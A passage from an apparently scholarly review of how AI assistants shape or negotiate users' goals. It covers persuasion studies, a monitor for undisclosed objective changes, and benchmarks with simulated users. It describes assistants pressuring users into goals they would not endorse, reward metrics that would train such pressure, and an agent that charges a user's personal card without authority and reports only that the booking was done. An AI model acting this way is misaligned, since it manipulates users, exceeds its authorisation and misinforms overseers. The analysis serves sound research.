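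ParetoUD, proposed in the same paper, accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction under every θ the person could reach. It then picks a passing policy that no other passing policy can beat under one θ without doing worse under another.

The hotel example shows how strict ParetoUD is. Suppose the traveller would book the near hotel without help, and could come to care only about thrift or only about rest. The near hotel scores 4 for thrift and 9 for rest. The guesthouse next to the venue scores 8 on both, but ParetoUD rejects it because it scores one point lower on rest. ParetoUD would allow a discount at the near hotel, because that improves thrift and leaves rest unchanged.

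These are toy problems, which can show that an objective sometimes fails but not how often it would fail in practice. They also assume that the designer knows every θ and how each action changes it. Carroll and colleagues reply that this strengthens their conclusion, since the difficulty remains even with full knowledge. The same mathematics can also describe welcome influence, since Bob's numbers would fit a man who hates his first run but comes to love running. The designer must therefore either have the system act only where the benefit is unambiguous, which may mean it hardly acts at all, or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk being wrong.

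### Conditions for acceptable change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, take on that decision. They regard influence on preferences as unavoidable and propose limits on it. Their model separates what the system does from how it presents options and asks questions, and separates a person's preferences from their beliefs. It also divides preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. The system may pursue its best estimate of the person's well-being only under five conditions:

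- *Inner coherence*: the system must not set the layers against one another. If D(θₜ, sₜ) measures how far they disagree about what to do, Σₜ γᵗ D(θₜ, sₜ) must stay below a set tolerance.
- *Reflective endorsement*: looking back with their final preferences, θ_T, the person must not strongly prefer a readily available alternative to what happened.
- *Bounded influence*: the distance between the person's expected preferences with the system and under a baseline must stay below a limit at each step, and its sum must stay within a budget.
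- *Epistemic integrity*: the expected error in the factual beliefs behind the person's preferences must not grow.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure the system is of what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Kanwal and Tran give no formula for the last condition. They suggest possible measures for the others but leave open how to divide preferences into layers, which distances and baseline to use, and where to set the tolerances. They present the framework as a starting point and have not tested it.

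Epistemic integrity is probably the easiest condition to check, at least for simple facts such as the length of a commute. But it allows an assistant to keep quiet about the eight o'clock talk, because silence does not change the traveller's mistaken belief. An assistant could also mention only the true facts that favour its own proposal.

Researchers could measure reflective endorsement by asking travellers about the booking a week after the trip. This would detect regret, but it would miss a successful manipulation, because Bob, once converted, endorses the change.

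Bounded influence has to detect such cases, which requires knowing what the person would have wanted without the assistant's influence. Nobody can observe this for an individual, but researchers can estimate it for a group by randomly assigning people to different assistants. However, changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the averages, as in Li and colleagues' check for influence in GATE.

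Choosing the baseline is also a value judgement. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention as the baseline for some uses and a human tutor for education. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. The size of a change also doesn't show whether it was legitimate, since one sentence about an early talk may change a traveller's mind more than an hour of flattery. A company could use the conditions to monitor an assistant across many users, but not yet to establish that a particular person's change of goal was acceptable.

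### Tracing who shaped the goal

Researchers can at least use conversation logs to trace who introduced each requirement and what led up to it. Kim and colleagues built a tool for this, CoTrace, and used it to analyse the 638 conversations described earlier. The AI systems' 11–26% share covers goal shaping at every level, not just high-level goals. In data analysis, chat systems created 47% of the individual requirements.

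CoTrace also looks for indirect influence, where one side's remark or draft leads the other to state a requirement. The researchers classified a small sample of these cases by hand. In 60% of the cases where the assistant influenced a requirement that the user stated, it did so by producing something for the user to react to. A count of who first stated each requirement would credit all of these requirements to the user.

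In simulations with a language model as the user, the share of requirements introduced by the assistant rose from 31% to 70% when the simulated user could give only loose directions. The assistants carried out 35% of their own requirements in the same turn they introduced them, before the user could object. This extra goal shaping did not produce better work, as the correlation between the number of requirements and the quality of the output was −0.002.

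Ten people then planned trips with a language model and inspected CoTrace's analysis of their own conversations. Nine said it showed them something they hadn't noticed. One remarked, "although I agree with the final outputs, I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". In the largest consistent change, participants' ratings of their own contribution to the execution fell by 1.8 points on a five-point scale. Their ratings of the model's part in shaping the goal changed by 1.6 points on average, but some rose and others fell, and they ended slightly lower overall. People seem to misjudge the system's influence on their goals, but they don't consistently underestimate it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the scores on the screen may also have swayed participants' second ratings.

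CoTrace cannot distinguish welcome influence from unwelcome influence. It would count a suggestion the traveller was glad to hear the same as one that wore them down.

### How well AI systems persuade

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a conversation can change people's opinions when an AI system is trying to persuade them. In three of the four experiments, participants rated a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or AI persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics. The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, shifted opinion more than every group of human persuaders. They beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points and elite debaters by 4.6, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, researched them in advance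 and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Of the participants who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and an AI system raised it by 21.3 pence.

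The AI systems' advantage seems to come from writing more. They averaged 294 words per reply, while the debaters averaged 54. When the researchers limited a system to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had practised against AI. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate. A person's own judgement is therefore a weak defence against a long, confident case for a new goal.

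Among participants whom the researchers reached again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is more reassuring for political opinions than for bookings, because a traveller who pays within minutes can be stuck with a booking after the preference behind it has faded.

Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their systems to persuade, mostly on political questions, and paid people to take part. The experiments show what an assistant might achieve if its training or its owner rewarded acceptance, but they don't measure how often assistants press people to change their goals. They also show that researchers can estimate something close to bounded influence by using the control conversation as the baseline.

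### Pressure in the hotel example

The assistant's proposal to arrive on Sunday was worth 12 to travellers who would accept it on reflection and 0 to the rest, and the two groups were equally large. Suppose the assistant now argues for Sunday at length, and acceptance rises from 50% to 80% without any change in what travellers would endorse on reflection. Half still get a booking worth 12, and three in ten get one worth 0. The remaining two in ten refuse, say whether price or distance matters more, and get the 9.6 that this question is worth. The expected utility is:

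0.5 × 12 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 9.6 = 7.92

| Approach | Travellers who accept Sunday | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the request literally | – | 6.8 |
| Ask about price and distance | – | 9.6 |
| Propose Sunday without pressure, then ask those who refuse | 50% | 10.8 |
| Propose Sunday with pressure, then ask those who refuse | 80% | 7.92 |

None of the four figures includes the burden of answering. Pressure makes proposing a plan, otherwise the best approach, worse than asking a single neutral question. The proposal loses its advantage over asking once pressure leads just one in eight of the travellers who would not endorse the plan to accept it.

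A company that tracked acceptance would see an improvement from 50% to 80%. Satisfaction scores could be just as misleading. If the pressured travellers talked themselves into rating the booking 12, the average would be 11.52, higher than for the honest proposal. A system trained on either measure would learn to put more pressure on travellers.

### Safeguards and their limits

Dutta and colleagues suggest a rule that the user's preferences prevail whenever they conflict with the system's. This would stop an assistant from booking Sunday if the traveller refused, but not if the assistant first persuaded the traveller to accept Sunday, because their preferences would no longer conflict.

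Dutta and colleagues also suggest a separate monitor, a second agent that alerts the expert to any change in the objective that the first agent did not clearly communicate. A monitor could flag a Sunday check-in buried in a ten-step itinerary. But it would not flag the pressured traveller's change to Sunday, because the assistant communicated that change clearly. A stricter monitor could compare the current goal with the traveller's original words and point out what the assistant left out of its argument. Dutta and colleagues require that the first agent be unable to manipulate the monitor, but they don't explain how to guarantee this.

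Letting people edit what an agent stores about them addresses influence that builds up over time. The position paper *SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026) proposes five principles for aligning agents with people during use. One concerns what the agent carries forward, and treats alignment as something people must be able to revise. In the paper's example, a user booking a flight says that a less convenient airport is fine if it saves at least $100. If the agent stores this preference and the user keeps accepting the results, a choice made for one trip can become the default for all of them, even after the user has come to care more about a shorter journey to the airport. Long and Chilton recommend letting people edit stored preferences and permissions, and having the agent ask whether to keep the trade-off for future trips.

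An editable record helps only users who look at it. The paper describes a user who, after several good bookings, checks the summary and no longer reads the full itinerary. Long and Chilton have not tested whether people would correct their records. Frequent reminders might prompt them to do so, but would be another burden.

A pause before commitment gives the person time to reconsider, and the commitment rules described earlier already require one for a change of goal. In the hotel example, if a pause led half of the pressured travellers to back out and answer the question about price and distance, expected utility would rise from 7.92 to 9.36. Nearly six in ten would have to do so to match the 9.6 achieved by asking. The persuasion experiments don't show whether an hour or a night would be enough, because the researchers measured opinions right after the conversation and then not again for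 months.

Requiring the system to speak before it acts can also increase its influence. When Kim and colleagues made simulated assistants send a message before every use of a tool, the assistants contributed to 43% of the requirements, up from 25%. Each message gives the system a chance to propose something as well as giving the person a chance to object. Persuasion seems to depend heavily on how much the system says, so limiting the length of proposals might help, although a short proposal can still mislead.

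### Influence without proposals

Defenders of negotiation can fairly reply that the alternatives influence people too. Kanwal and Tran describe elicitation as itself an intervention and cite classic experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they read its survival rate than when they read the equivalent death rate. A travel assistant could ask, "Would you like to save money by staying a little further out?" If this wording led half of the travellers who care about rest to answer "price", the expected utility of asking would fall from 9.6 to 8.2, even though nobody had proposed a new goal.

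An assistant that follows instructions influences people through its defaults. If it fills every gap in a traveller's instructions with the cheapest option, it decides what the traveller experiences and, over many trips, perhaps what they come to see as normal. If it proposes a change instead, the traveller can at least see it and reject it.

Preference elicitation and instruction following aren't neutral either, but the risks aren't equal. A leading question pushes people toward one of the answers its designer has already thought of, whereas a negotiating system can introduce a new goal, argue for it and adapt its argument to each objection. Designers should judge all three approaches by whether people would endorse the result on reflection and with the relevant facts. This test matters most for negotiation because the system has more ways to fail it.

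### Who decides when they disagree

When the person and the system disagree about the goal, the person should decide, though the system may decline to help. For example, an assistant can mention once that travelling on Sunday is cheaper, but if the traveller says no, it should book within the traveller's dates. The assistant might be right that Sunday would suit the traveller, but if a system can overrule people whenever it is confident, they cannot correct its mistakes about their interests.

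The rule is harder to apply when people disagree with their earlier selves, as Alice does. Carroll and colleagues do not settle whether her earlier or current preference should prevail. As a reasonable compromise, the assistant could remind her of her earlier request and the reason for it, then do as she now asks. If she had wanted more protection, she could have set a delay in advance, such as a day's wait before any change takes effect. The assistant would then enforce a limit Alice chose rather than its own view of her diet.

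The person also needs authority over how the system argues for a goal and what it remembers, not just over the goal itself. In one of Long and Chilton's examples, an agent booking a flight finds that the company's payment account has expired, charges the user's personal card, and reports only that the flight is booked. The user had authorised the booking but not the use of that card. Asking for a hotel likewise doesn't authorise an assistant to pressure the traveller, whereas a smoker who asks an assistant to keep arguing with them has authorised pressure.

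## Tests with simulated users

An assistant must find out what a person wants before it can leave the final decision to them. To test whether assistants can find this out, researchers have mostly used *simulated users*, language models that play the person in a conversation. A real traveller is the only one who can say whether a booking served their goal, but researchers write a simulated traveller's goal themselves, so they can check the booking against it.

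A typical test starts from a task with complete instructions and a known right answer. Researchers delete part of the instructions or make it vague, and give the missing details to the simulated user. The agent works from the incomplete request and may ask questions. A program then scores the result against the original task. For example, "Book a room within a ten-minute walk of the venue, Monday to Thursday" could become "Book a room for the conference, Monday to Thursday". An agent that asks about location can learn about the ten-minute limit, while one that guesses may book a hotel that is too far away and fail.

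### A request that arrives in pieces

In the best-known of these tests, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*) split 600 complete instructions into small pieces. A simulated user gave the model at most one piece per message until it had revealed them all. The instructions covered six kinds of task, from writing Python functions to summarising documents.

In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to work out how long he needs to have 60. The simulated user first asks only when Jay will be ready for his snowball fight, then supplies the other facts one at a time. A model that answers as soon as it has the rate and the target will give three hours, but the correct answer is five because some of the snowballs melt.

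Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. They report that performance fell from about 90% when models received the whole instruction at once to 65% when they received it in pieces, and that the proportional drop, averaged over the six tasks, was 39%. When all the pieces were put into one message as a list, models kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The conversations gave models an advantage, because each one ended as soon as any attempted answer was correct.

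The models' reliability fell much more than their ability. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times per model and compared the best runs with the worst. The best runs scored 16% lower than with a single message, but the gap between best and worst more than doubled, to about 50 points. Models tended to propose a full solution too early, assume missing details, and then keep building on that solution after the user supplied facts that contradicted it.

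Repeating the request helps only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93% when it got the whole instruction at once and 59% when it got the instruction in pieces. When the user restated everything in a last message, it reached 77%. The model had the complete request by then, so its own earlier attempts were probably still causing errors. This matters for goal negotiation because the goal takes shape over several messages, and a model that keeps building on its first draft will continue to work toward the goal the person started with.

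### Whether newer models still get lost

Models released since then still show the loss. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on the four tasks with clear right answers, revealing the pieces in a logical order. The model's scores averaged 91% with the complete instructions (the paper prints 92.7%) and 48.5% with the pieces. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) reported losses in all five models it tested on the six original kinds of task. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 0.137 and Grok 4.5 lost 0.164, somewhat less than the 0.193 lost by GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

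The same researchers replayed conversations after replacing each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". On the tasks with a single right answer, this fixed 51% of the failed conversations but caused 15% of the successful ones to fail. The average score over all tasks rose by only 0.027. Earlier replies can therefore mislead a model, but they can also contain work that later replies depend on, so deleting all of them is a poor solution.

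Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to the simulated user, which never corrects a wrong assumption, so the model can treat each new message as approval of what it has done so far. They also argue that larger models or better training alone can't solve the problem, because the user's words leave out some of what the user wants. This argument doesn't fit the test well, since the user has supplied every necessary fact by the end. Their remedy also suggests that the model could find those facts in the conversation. A second model, given a few rules drawn from past failures, rewrote the conversation as one complete request, which raised GPT-5.2's average to 72.6%.

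Training seems to help too. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training five small open models on their own answers to complete requests largely closed the gap. Giving models access to documents is less effective. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), the loss persisted with every retrieval method tested, and splitting up a question also changed which documents the search found.

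### What happens when the goal or the limits are missing

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents do when missing facts are never supplied, whereas Laban and colleagues' test always supplies them eventually. Huang and colleagues adapted 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions and scheduling meetings, and wrote seven versions of each. One version is complete, and in each of the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. Context means the background needed to do the work, such as which data source to trust, and constraints are limits on what the agent may do or access.

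The tests covered five models in each of four *harnesses*, the software that manages a model's context and tools, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run counted as a success only if it achieved both completion and compliance. Completion means the agent produced the required result through the required steps. Compliance means it broke none of the original task's constraints, including any it was never told about.

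| Version of the task | Completion | Compliance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, an unclear goal lowered completion by 57 points and compliance by only about 5. Unclear constraints lowered compliance by 73 points and completion by only 2. A violated constraint is harder for a user to notice than an incomplete task, because the agent delivers what looks like finished work. Unclear context also lowered completion and made agents process far more text, probably because they had to search through and compare possible sources.

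The bottom row exaggerates the danger, however. In the complete version of the scheduling task, the instructions forbid the agent to open protected profiles and validation packets. The version without constraints drops this ban and tells the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful", but the scoring counts doing so as a violation. An agent that follows the instruction therefore fails, so a success rate of zero is weak evidence of how agents treat unstated limits. The ambiguous version is a fairer test because it keeps a general ban on secret material but describes the same files as part of the submission process.

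Agents seldom asked for the missing information. In three of the harnesses, they asked in roughly one in ten runs on the incomplete tasks, and in the fourth, NullClaw, in just over one in four. Nobody answered these requests, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped by replacing the result of each run that contained a request with the same agent's average result on the complete version of the task. By this estimate, answers would raise the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing, perhaps because an agent that doesn't know about a limit has no obvious reason to ask about it.

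The estimate assumes that the user would supply everything and that the agent would then work as well as if it had known from the start. The results with requests given in pieces make the second assumption doubtful, but the estimate is still useful for comparing types of gap. For goals, the estimated success rate is higher when the information is missing (36.6%) than when it is ambiguous (31.6%), although the order is reversed without answers. Agents probably recognise a missing goal more easily than a vague one.

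The choice of agent also depends on how complete the request is. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna were the two most successful models on complete tasks, but came fourth and fifth out of five on incomplete ones.

### How much the answers recover

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes a simulated user who answers the agent's questions. The tasks can take dozens or hundreds of steps, and each question interrupts a user who is supposed to be doing other work. The tasks come from three existing tests: MCP-Atlas, which requires agents to use a range of software tools; SWE-Bench Pro, in which they repair code; and TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace.

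They removed information as follows:

1. A language model divides the instructions into segments and labels each as part of the goal, a constraint, an input or the context.
2. It estimates how badly the agent needs each segment and how easily the agent could guess it. A segment gets high priority if it is important and hard to guess.
3. The system deletes one or two segments. It can also replace them with vague phrases such as "the file", although the released tasks use deletion.
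4. Agents attempt the shortened task several times. The gap is *outcome-critical* if they always fail, *divergent* if their results vary, and *benign* if they reliably work out what is missing.

The agent can call a tool to ask the simulated user a question. The user answers only questions about the deleted segments and, for any other question, tells the agent to use its judgement. The MCP-Atlas results show the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

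| Model | Complete instructions | Information removed | Removed, but user available | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

The fall from the first column to the second is partly due to how Pu and colleagues selected tasks. They kept only tasks that Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had solved, and chose half of the shortened versions because agents had always failed them. So the drop doesn't measure how much missing information hurts performance in ordinary work. The recovery is more informative, because it is the difference between results on the same shortened tasks with and without a user. Asking the user recovered more than half of the loss for three of the four models in the table, but no model recovered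 all of it.

The benefit varied more on the other tests. In code repair, GPT-5.2's score rose from 69% without a user to 91% with one, slightly above its score with complete instructions. Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% without a user and did no better with one, because it asked questions in only 11% of attempts. In the simulated workplace, the gains were between 4 and 7 points, even for GPT-5.2, which asked questions in 87% of attempts.

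GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions as Sonnet 4.5 to achieve the same 32-point gain on MCP-Atlas. Pu and colleagues then varied what they told Sonnet 4.5 about how busy the user was. The score in this test is the average share of each task's checkpoints that the agent passed, which was 39.3% without a user.

| What the agent knew about the user | Questions in 300 attempts | Gain in checkpoints passed |
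|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Doing other work but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Waiting to answer questions | 266 | 25.6 points |

The first 124 questions added about 0.13 points each. The agent asked the waiting user 142 more questions than the busy one, and these added about 0.06 points each. We would expect this decline from the value of information if the agent asks its most useful questions first. But Pu and colleagues don't weigh the user's time against these gains, so we can't tell from their figures when the agent should have stopped asking.

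### Hidden preferences in travel planning

The simulated user in these tests answers plainly, but the one in *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) only hints at its preferences. It asks for help with parts of a trip, such as flights, hotels, restaurants or car hire, and has several hidden preferences for each. It reveals a preference when the agent asks about the right subject, or after several turns without progress. For example, a traveller who wants a direct flight might say that their schedule is tight and they want to spend little time in transit. The agent then searches a list that includes suitable, unsuitable and irrelevant options. It scores 1 point for choosing the best option, 0.8 for another suitable one and 0 for any other.

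When each of the 11 models could choose one option per category, GPT-4o had the highest average score, 0.33, and uncovered 27% of the preferences. Claude Sonnet 4 uncovered more, 34%, but scored slightly lower, at 0.31. When models could submit several options and the program counted only the best, GPT-4o's score rose to 0.71, although it uncovered just 15% of the preferences. Offering a wide selection had replaced asking about preferences. This could suit a traveller who recognises a good hotel on sight, but a real traveller would have to read through the options and might not choose the one the program counted as best.

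Qian and colleagues describe the user's goals as evolving, but the preferences and correct options are set before the conversation begins, and only the agent's knowledge of them changes. Their follow-up paper, *UserRL* (2025), turns UserBench and other tasks into eight environments for training agents, and *InfoPO* (2026) uses the same eight to train agents to ask informative questions. Each episode still begins with an incomplete request or a hidden rule or goal.

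One of the eight, PersuadeGym, does let the simulated user change its mind. The agent argues for a given position and is rewarded for moving the user towards it. This is closer to the pressured Sunday booking than to goal negotiation, because the position is set before the conversation starts and the reward doesn't depend on whether the user is better off adopting it.

*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Tack et al., 2026) found that models can also do worse when a user revises their intent over several turns. An assistant that can't keep up with such revisions will struggle to negotiate, since changing the goal is useless if the assistant keeps serving the old one. But keeping up requires less of the assistant than suggesting a better goal does.

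### Asking, asking well and doing better

An agent can ask at the right time but word the question badly, or ask a good question and then fail to use the answer. A single score doesn't show which of these happened, and the tests differ in what they record.

| Test | Does the agent ask when it should? | Is the question good? | Does the result improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM-Bench | Share of runs with a request, by type of gap | Not scored | Estimated from the complete version |
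| LHAW | Questions per attempt, by how much the gap matters | A language model's verdict, and the gain per question | Measured with and without a user |
| UserBench | Not scored separately | Share of messages that reach a hidden preference | Score of the options chosen, with no version without a user |

LHAW gives the clearest evidence on when models ask questions. Sonnet 4.5 asked about one question per attempt when missing information was critical to the outcome and the user was waiting, and about one question every five attempts when the gap was benign and the user was busy. Whether it asked evidently depended partly on whether a question was necessary.

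The evidence on question quality is weaker. A language model reviewed the attempts in which agents had asked the user something, and it found fault with the questions in 97% of GPT-5.2's attempts. The most common fault across models was combining several questions in one message. Yet GPT-5.2 gained from the user on MCP-Atlas, and no other model gained more. Either the reviewer was too strict or compound questions do little harm when a simulated user answers every part. Busy people might answer only the first part, though they might also prefer one long message to several interruptions.

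In UserBench, GPT-4o scored highest even though only 28% of its messages to the user uncovered a real preference. The customer-service agent failed four tasks in five even when it had the whole goal, so good questions don't guarantee good results either. Tests therefore need to record both questions and outcomes to show whether asking helps and why an agent failed.

### How closely simulated users resemble people

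All these results depend on whether people would have responded as the simulated users did. Two studies from 2026 tested this with τ-Bench, the customer-service test. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks with the same agent. The simulated users were more cooperative than the people and more like one another. They gave more information at the start and were less likely to push back when the conversation went wrong.

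*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people recruited in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing the language model that played the user changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 points, more than many of the differences between agents that such tests report. Simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. They were worst at standing in for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a developer who relied on them could miss problems that affect those groups most.

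The direction of the error in a particular test is harder to determine. Laban and colleagues think their results underestimate the loss in real conversations, because their simulated user always stays on the subject and eventually supplies everything. Liu and colleagues' criticism implies that such results overestimate the loss, since a real person who saw a wrong assumption would often correct it. The comparison with 451 people partly supports that criticism, because people pushed back more. But people also withhold facts, as Tang and colleagues' participants did far more often than a simulated user. The size of the loss with real users remains uncertain, and it may differ between people who check each draft and people who don't.

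Tests that reward asking are more likely to overstate its value, since their simulated users always know the answer and never mind the interruption.

### Errors in scoring

Automatic scoring adds its own errors. Laban and colleagues inspected several hundred conversations by hand and found mistakes by the simulated user or the scoring software in fewer than 5%. Fewer than 2% contained a mistake that put the model at a disadvantage. This shows that the software mostly worked as designed, but not whether real people talk like the simulated user.

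Strict rules can also reject acceptable work. In one AM-Bench run, an agent setting directory permissions used four of the five required tools but never ran the final check. The scoring program recorded the task as incomplete, whether or not the permissions were right. The comparison of simulated users with people found that τ-Bench's pass-or-fail score doesn't capture the full range of outcomes or the quality of the conversation. A simulated user's opinion isn't a safe replacement for the rules, because the simulated users in that study often rated the agent more favourably than people did.

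Checking an automatic judge against human raters, as the developers of GOOD did, catches some of these errors.

### When the right answer is fixed in advance

The most serious limit of these tests for studying goal negotiation is that success is defined before the conversation starts. In one AM-Bench task, the complete instructions ask for the number of lines in a file. The version with an ambiguous goal says "Pick a suitable summary of the workspace input file", but the line count is still the only correct answer. An agent that clearly described the file's contents would fail, even though most people would probably find that a more suitable summary.

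LHAW partly avoids this by discarding cases where deleting words creates a different but sensible task, such as when "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "Find me all users". This makes the scoring fairer, but it also means that every remaining task has one intended goal for the agent to recover.

The hotel example shows how a fixed goal can penalise an agent that negotiates. Suppose the hidden goal includes the Monday-to-Thursday dates. An agent that follows the request literally scores 6.8, and one that asks a single question about price and distance scores 9.6, a gain of 2.8 per question. A third agent first proposes arriving on Sunday. The simulated user always refuses, so the agent then asks about price and distance and also scores 9.6. Because it asked two questions, its gain per question is only 1.4.

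With real travellers, half of whom would welcome the Sunday arrival, the third agent would score 10.8 after an average of 1.5 questions, a gain of about 2.7 per question. It would be the best of the three agents and almost as efficient as the one that only asks. Under the fixed goal, it looks half as efficient as the agent that only asks and no better, so an agent trained on such a test would learn to stop making proposals.

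These tests are a reasonable measure of preference elicitation. Many requests do have a settled goal, and an agent that can't recover a missing date is unlikely to negotiate well. A fixed answer also prevents an agent from scoring well by talking the user into something easier. But these points don't justify treating a high score as evidence that an assistant can help someone arrive at a better goal.

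A graded score, like the one in Decision-Oriented Dialogue, would let an unexpected plan beat the expected one, as long as the researchers had specified the user's preferences fully enough to score it. To go further, they would need a simulated user whose preferences could change, and a rule for which changes count as improvements. The simulated user would also have to turn down bad proposals about as often as people do. If it were as agreeable as the ones tested so far, the agent that pushes hardest could score highest. Researchers would still have to check the results with people, who can say afterwards whether they are glad they changed their minds.

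## Studies with real people

In most studies with real people, the researchers fixed the goal beforehand. To interpret a study, a reader needs to know what the researchers compared and measured, who took part, and whether the conversation could change the goal or only reveal it.

### CollabLLM: rewarding the rest of the conversation

Rating replies one at a time gives a model an incentive to guess what the user wants. To counter this, *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a model for the likely effect of a reply on the rest of the conversation. In one example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model writes the program at once and, without checking, makes it remove common words that the user wanted to keep. CollabLLM first asks about the user's preferences. A judge that looks only at the single reply rates the finished program higher,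 but the question scores higher when the score covers the next two or three turns.

The training calculates the reward for a reply in three steps:

1. The model writes a possible reply, m.
2. GPT-4o-mini, playing a user with a hidden goal g, continues the conversation with the model for a few turns. The program samples several such continuations.
3. The program scores each whole conversation and averages the scores.

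With h for the conversation so far and f for the future turns, the reward is:

MR(m) = E[ R(h + m + f | g) ]

The score R combines credit for matching a reference solution to g, a penalty for length, and a language model's rating of how interactive the conversation was. Looking two turns ahead gave the best balance between results and computation.

As in most tests with simulated users, the hidden goal never changes. For documents, the reference is an already published article. CollabLLM makes suggestions, such as adding anecdotes to an essay, but its training cannot reward an improvement in the goal.

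Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and compared it with the same model prompted to ask clarifying questions. With simulated users, their best version raised the share of working programs from 11% to 13% and the share of correct maths answers from 12.5% to 16.5%. The 18.5% improvement they report averages the relative gains on these low scores and on a document score. On a separate set of questions, the trained model, CollabLLM, asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, compared with 16% for the untrained model. But it also asked in 28% of clear cases, compared with 10%, so part of the increase came from asking more often whether or not the question was ambiguous.

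The human study had 201 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Each had to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement, and began with only a rough idea. They spent at least eight turns with one of three assistants, without knowing which: the untrained model, the model prompted to ask questions, or CollabLLM. They then rated the document and the conversation from 1 to 10.

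Documents written with CollabLLM received an average rating of 8.5. Of the people who used it, 56.9% rated their document very good, compared with 39.3% of those who used the untrained model. Wu and colleagues report a 17.6% increase in satisfaction. This matches the gap between those percentages, so it is probably a difference in percentage points and not a rise in the average rating. The percentages are consistent with groups of 58 and 61 people. If those were the group sizes, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about zero to 35 points.

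People spent 10.4% less time with CollabLLM than with the untrained model and 15.6% less than with the prompted model, which some found repetitive. Everyone had to complete eight turns, so the time difference partly reflects quicker turns and doesn't show how soon people would have chosen to stop.

Participants' goals could change, and one praised CollabLLM for "making you think of things you never thought of". But Wu and colleagues did not compare people's goals before and after the conversation, so we can't tell how often they changed. Participants were the right people to judge whether a document suited them, but they had just finished the conversation that produced it, and enjoying that conversation could have raised their ratings.

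### Logs of deployed agents

Records of ordinary use avoid the artificial tasks of an experiment. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines millions of interactions, including 500,000 sessions with the programming agent Claude Code. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People also interrupted more often as tasks became more complex, but the agent's questions increased faster and outnumbered the interruptions.

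People supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. Users with about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary. The default settings, which require approval, may explain part of the change.

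The reasons for stopping give some idea of whether the goal was under discussion. Claude Code stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and less often to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%) or to get approval (11%). People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and only 5% of interruptions changed the requirements. A choice between approaches can be a proposal about the goal, but in programming it often concerns only the method. The 5% probably understates how often goals changed, because people can also revise a request after the agent has finished a turn. Claude itself classified the reasons, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the conversations.

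These logs cannot show that asking caused better results, because the agent asks more often when the task is harder. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard. The agent asks in 10% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and asking always raises the chance of success by five points:

| | Success without asking | Success after asking |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 90% | 95% |
| Hard tasks | 40% | 45% |
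| All tasks in the log | 72% | 53% |

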